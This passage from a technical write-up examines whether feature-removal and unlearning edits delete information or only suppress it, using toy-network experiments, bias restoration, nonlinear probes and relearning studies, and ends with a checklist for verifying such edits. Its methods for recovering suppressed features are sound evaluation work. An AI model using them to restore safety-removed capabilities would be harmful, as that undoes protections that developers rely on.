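| None | 0.853 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| B's direction deleted | 0.499 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| B's output divided by 17 | 0.853 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| B's output suppressed by training | 0.504 | 0.020 | 0.023 |

Training gives the best result if we look only at behaviour. It makes B's output useless as a detector and leaves A unharmed, which no linear edit can do when the two directions are exact opposites. But the encoder has not changed, so the activation still contains everything the network represented about B.

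The row for division by 17 shows that minimising the penalised loss does not require making B undetectable. For an input where B has strength t, the penalised loss on its output y is (y − t)²/16 + y², which is smallest at y = t/17. That output is seventeen times too small but still identifies B as well as before. Training did not reach this solution. It usually pushed B's value below zero, and the ReLU then set it to zero.

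### Restoring one bias

In 100 networks with A and B in opposite directions, the team replaced one number, B's bias, with the value saved before suppression. The average AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815. The repaired output detected 35.5 per cent of inputs with B at a threshold that produced false alarms on about 1 per cent of inputs without B.

This is because suppression had lowered B's score but left it above A's. Suppose B adds 1 to the score before the ReLU, A subtracts 1, and suppression has lowered the bias from −0.1 to −1.5. The table compares two possible repairs, restoring the bias and replacing the ReLU with the absolute value of the score.

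| Input | Suppressed output | Bias restored | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Both repairs raise the output above zero on inputs with B, but the absolute value responds more strongly when B is missing. Testing only inputs with B would miss this, so a recovery test also needs controls without the target, including empty inputs and inputs with the feature most easily mistaken for the target. In the real networks, the absolute-value repair had an AUROC of 0.159 and ranked inputs with only A above matching inputs with only B in all 100 networks.

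An AUROC of 0.159 is also evidence that information about B remains, because reversing the order of the scores would give 0.841, well above the chance level of 0.5.

The last row of the table shows why recovery was incomplete. Because the two features are opposites, the activation records only the difference between their strengths. A alone at 0.3 produces the same contribution as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases. When the test compared only inputs containing B alone with those containing A alone, the restored bias reached an AUROC of 0.946.

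Restoring a bias is a diagnostic test that an outsider could not apply directly without the saved value. It also worked less well in other networks. When the encoder had learned its own arrangement of features, AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.540 after suppression, and restoring the bias raised it only to 0.658. In a network with an additional trainable layer, AUROC was 0.787 before suppression and 0.538 after the bias was restored, because the extra layer had changed too. With GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007 but left the AUROC at 0.851, so the output still identified B without any repair.

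### What flexible probes still detect

Freezing the encoder guarantees that B survives. When Samanta and colleagues trained the encoder at the same learning rate as the decoder, the length of B's direction vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then had no effect, and the AUROC was 0.501, about the same as chance.

To find the cause, they took the suppressed networks, unfroze the encoder and trained only on the 15 outputs other than B's. They tested the activations with a linear probe and with boosted trees, a classifier that adds up many small decision trees and can therefore detect nonlinear patterns.

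| Training | Length of B's vector | Linear probe | Boosted trees | Boosted trees, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression with frozen encoder | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Suppression with trainable encoder | 0.0023 | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |
| Then the 15 other outputs only | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| The same, with B absent from training inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |

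The third and fourth rows both start from the frozen-encoder networks in the first. Training the other outputs was enough to weaken B, but only when B appeared in the inputs. Their readings include interference from B, and the network can reduce the resulting error by shrinking B's vector. In a simplified case, where B is independent of the other features and the rest of the network stays fixed, B's vector v adds

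(σ² / n) vᵀHv

to the average error. Here σ² is the variance of B's strength, n is the number of other outputs, and H measures how strongly they respond to each direction. Training therefore shrinks the parts of v that disturb those outputs and leaves any other parts alone. If B helped to predict the other features, as a real safety concept often would, the network would have a reason to keep some of it.

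After B's vector had shrunk by about 99 per cent, the boosted trees still detected B with an AUROC of about 0.72, while the linear probe performed close to chance. Adding noise equal to a tenth of the activation's original typical size reduced the trees to chance as well. But a later layer receives the activation without that noise, and further training could amplify the remaining signal.

A linear probe's score can drop because the surrounding features have been rearranged, even when the target is intact. In the last row, B's vector had not changed, but the linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.702 because the directions of other features had moved. The trees still scored 0.927.

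These networks are tiny, and the team does not claim that language models forget in the same way. Still, the results show that a feature has not necessarily been deleted just because it no longer shows in the output or a linear probe fails to find it.

### Restoring features and relearning

In larger networks, testers can restore the internal features directly. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) applies this test to 12 methods for making image classifiers forget a class. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features for that class, then gives them the values they had in the original model. If the forgotten class returns in the predictions, the paper classifies the edit as suppression. Because the restored values come from the original model, this result shows that later layers can still use the features, but not that the edited model still computes them.

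Further training is a more practical test, because developers and users often fine-tune models after an edit. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) measures how many training steps a network needs to resume producing rules that earlier fine-tuning had removed from its output. Relearning took longer after longer fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to stronger suppression, which takes more steps to undo, rather than to gradual deletion. For the simplest level of rules, relearning was slower than learning from scratch. Slow recovery alone is therefore weak evidence that a feature is gone, while fast recovery is much stronger evidence that it remains.

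Further training can restore a removed feature even when the training data doesn't mention it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), fine-tuning on unrelated logical clauses could bring back an erased clause, and the weights moved almost entirely back along the direction in which the erasure had changed them. In tests on language models, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless examples with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material restored it more readily than examples on the same topic. A test that retrains only on related topics could therefore miss the examples that restore the material most easily.

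### A checklist after an edit

The checks below are ordered from least to most effort. Each needs prompts that were not used to fit the edit, and should compare the edited model with the original on the same prompts.

1. Geometry. Measure the remaining covariance between the target label and the activations, at the edited layer and at every later one. If some remains at the edited layer, the estimated direction was probably inaccurate or specific to the fitting data. If it is zero there but reappears later, other parts of the model are rebuilding the target. Also repeat the cosines from the overlap test that preceded the edit, because a protected direction that has moved or shrunk points to a poor choice of projection.

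2. Target behaviour. Test inputs with and without the target, and let the model finish its answers. If the behaviour persists, the model may use several directions, or the edited direction may predict the behaviour without causing it. If the output changes just as much when the target is absent, the edit is probably a general disturbance.

3. Capability. Use tasks on which the original model scores well above guessing, and enough of them. With 110 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of almost 5 points, compared with about 1.6 points for 1,000 questions. A real decline suggests that the target shares its direction with something the model needs, or that the edit is too strong. A weaker edit can distinguish the two, since shared information will usually suffer as soon as the target does.

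4. Other safety behaviours. Include at least two tests of harmful compliance, one of needless refusal, and tests of honesty, bias and social behaviour. Report the worst change and its sign next to any average. A failure here with steady capability scores suggests overlap with refusal or another safety direction, and the remedy is to add that direction to the protected set and fit the edit again. If two tests of the same behaviour disagree, the edit has probably affected only some kinds of request.

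5. Nonlinear probes. Train boosted trees or a small neural network on the edited activations and test it on separate data. If it succeeds where a linear probe fails, the edit has hidden the feature from linear readouts only. That may be acceptable when the aim is to change behaviour, but it is a failure when the aim is to delete information. The probe cannot show whether the model uses what remains, so a positive result calls for an intervention on those activations.

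6. Recovery after further training. Fine-tune copies of the edited model on a few target examples, on unrelated data, and on harmless data with a similar form. Count the steps until the behaviour returns, and check that it returns only where it should. Quick recovery suggests suppression. The comparison should be a model that never learned the behaviour, if one exists. For an edit applied only while the model runs, this check matters less, because the original weights still contain the feature and anyone who can switch off the edit gets it back.

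7. Random-direction controls. Repeat the earlier checks with random directions, using the same layers, number of dimensions and size of change. With 19 of them, the target direction has only a one in twenty chance of producing the largest effect by luck. If random directions change the target behaviour as much, the chosen direction is not special. If they cause the same side effects, the damage comes from the size of the disturbance and a better direction will not prevent it. The control must replace the target direction itself. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, tested planes made from the target direction and a random one. Steering became worse in most models, but Qwen2.5-7B remained easy to control, as one might expect when half of the plane is still the target.
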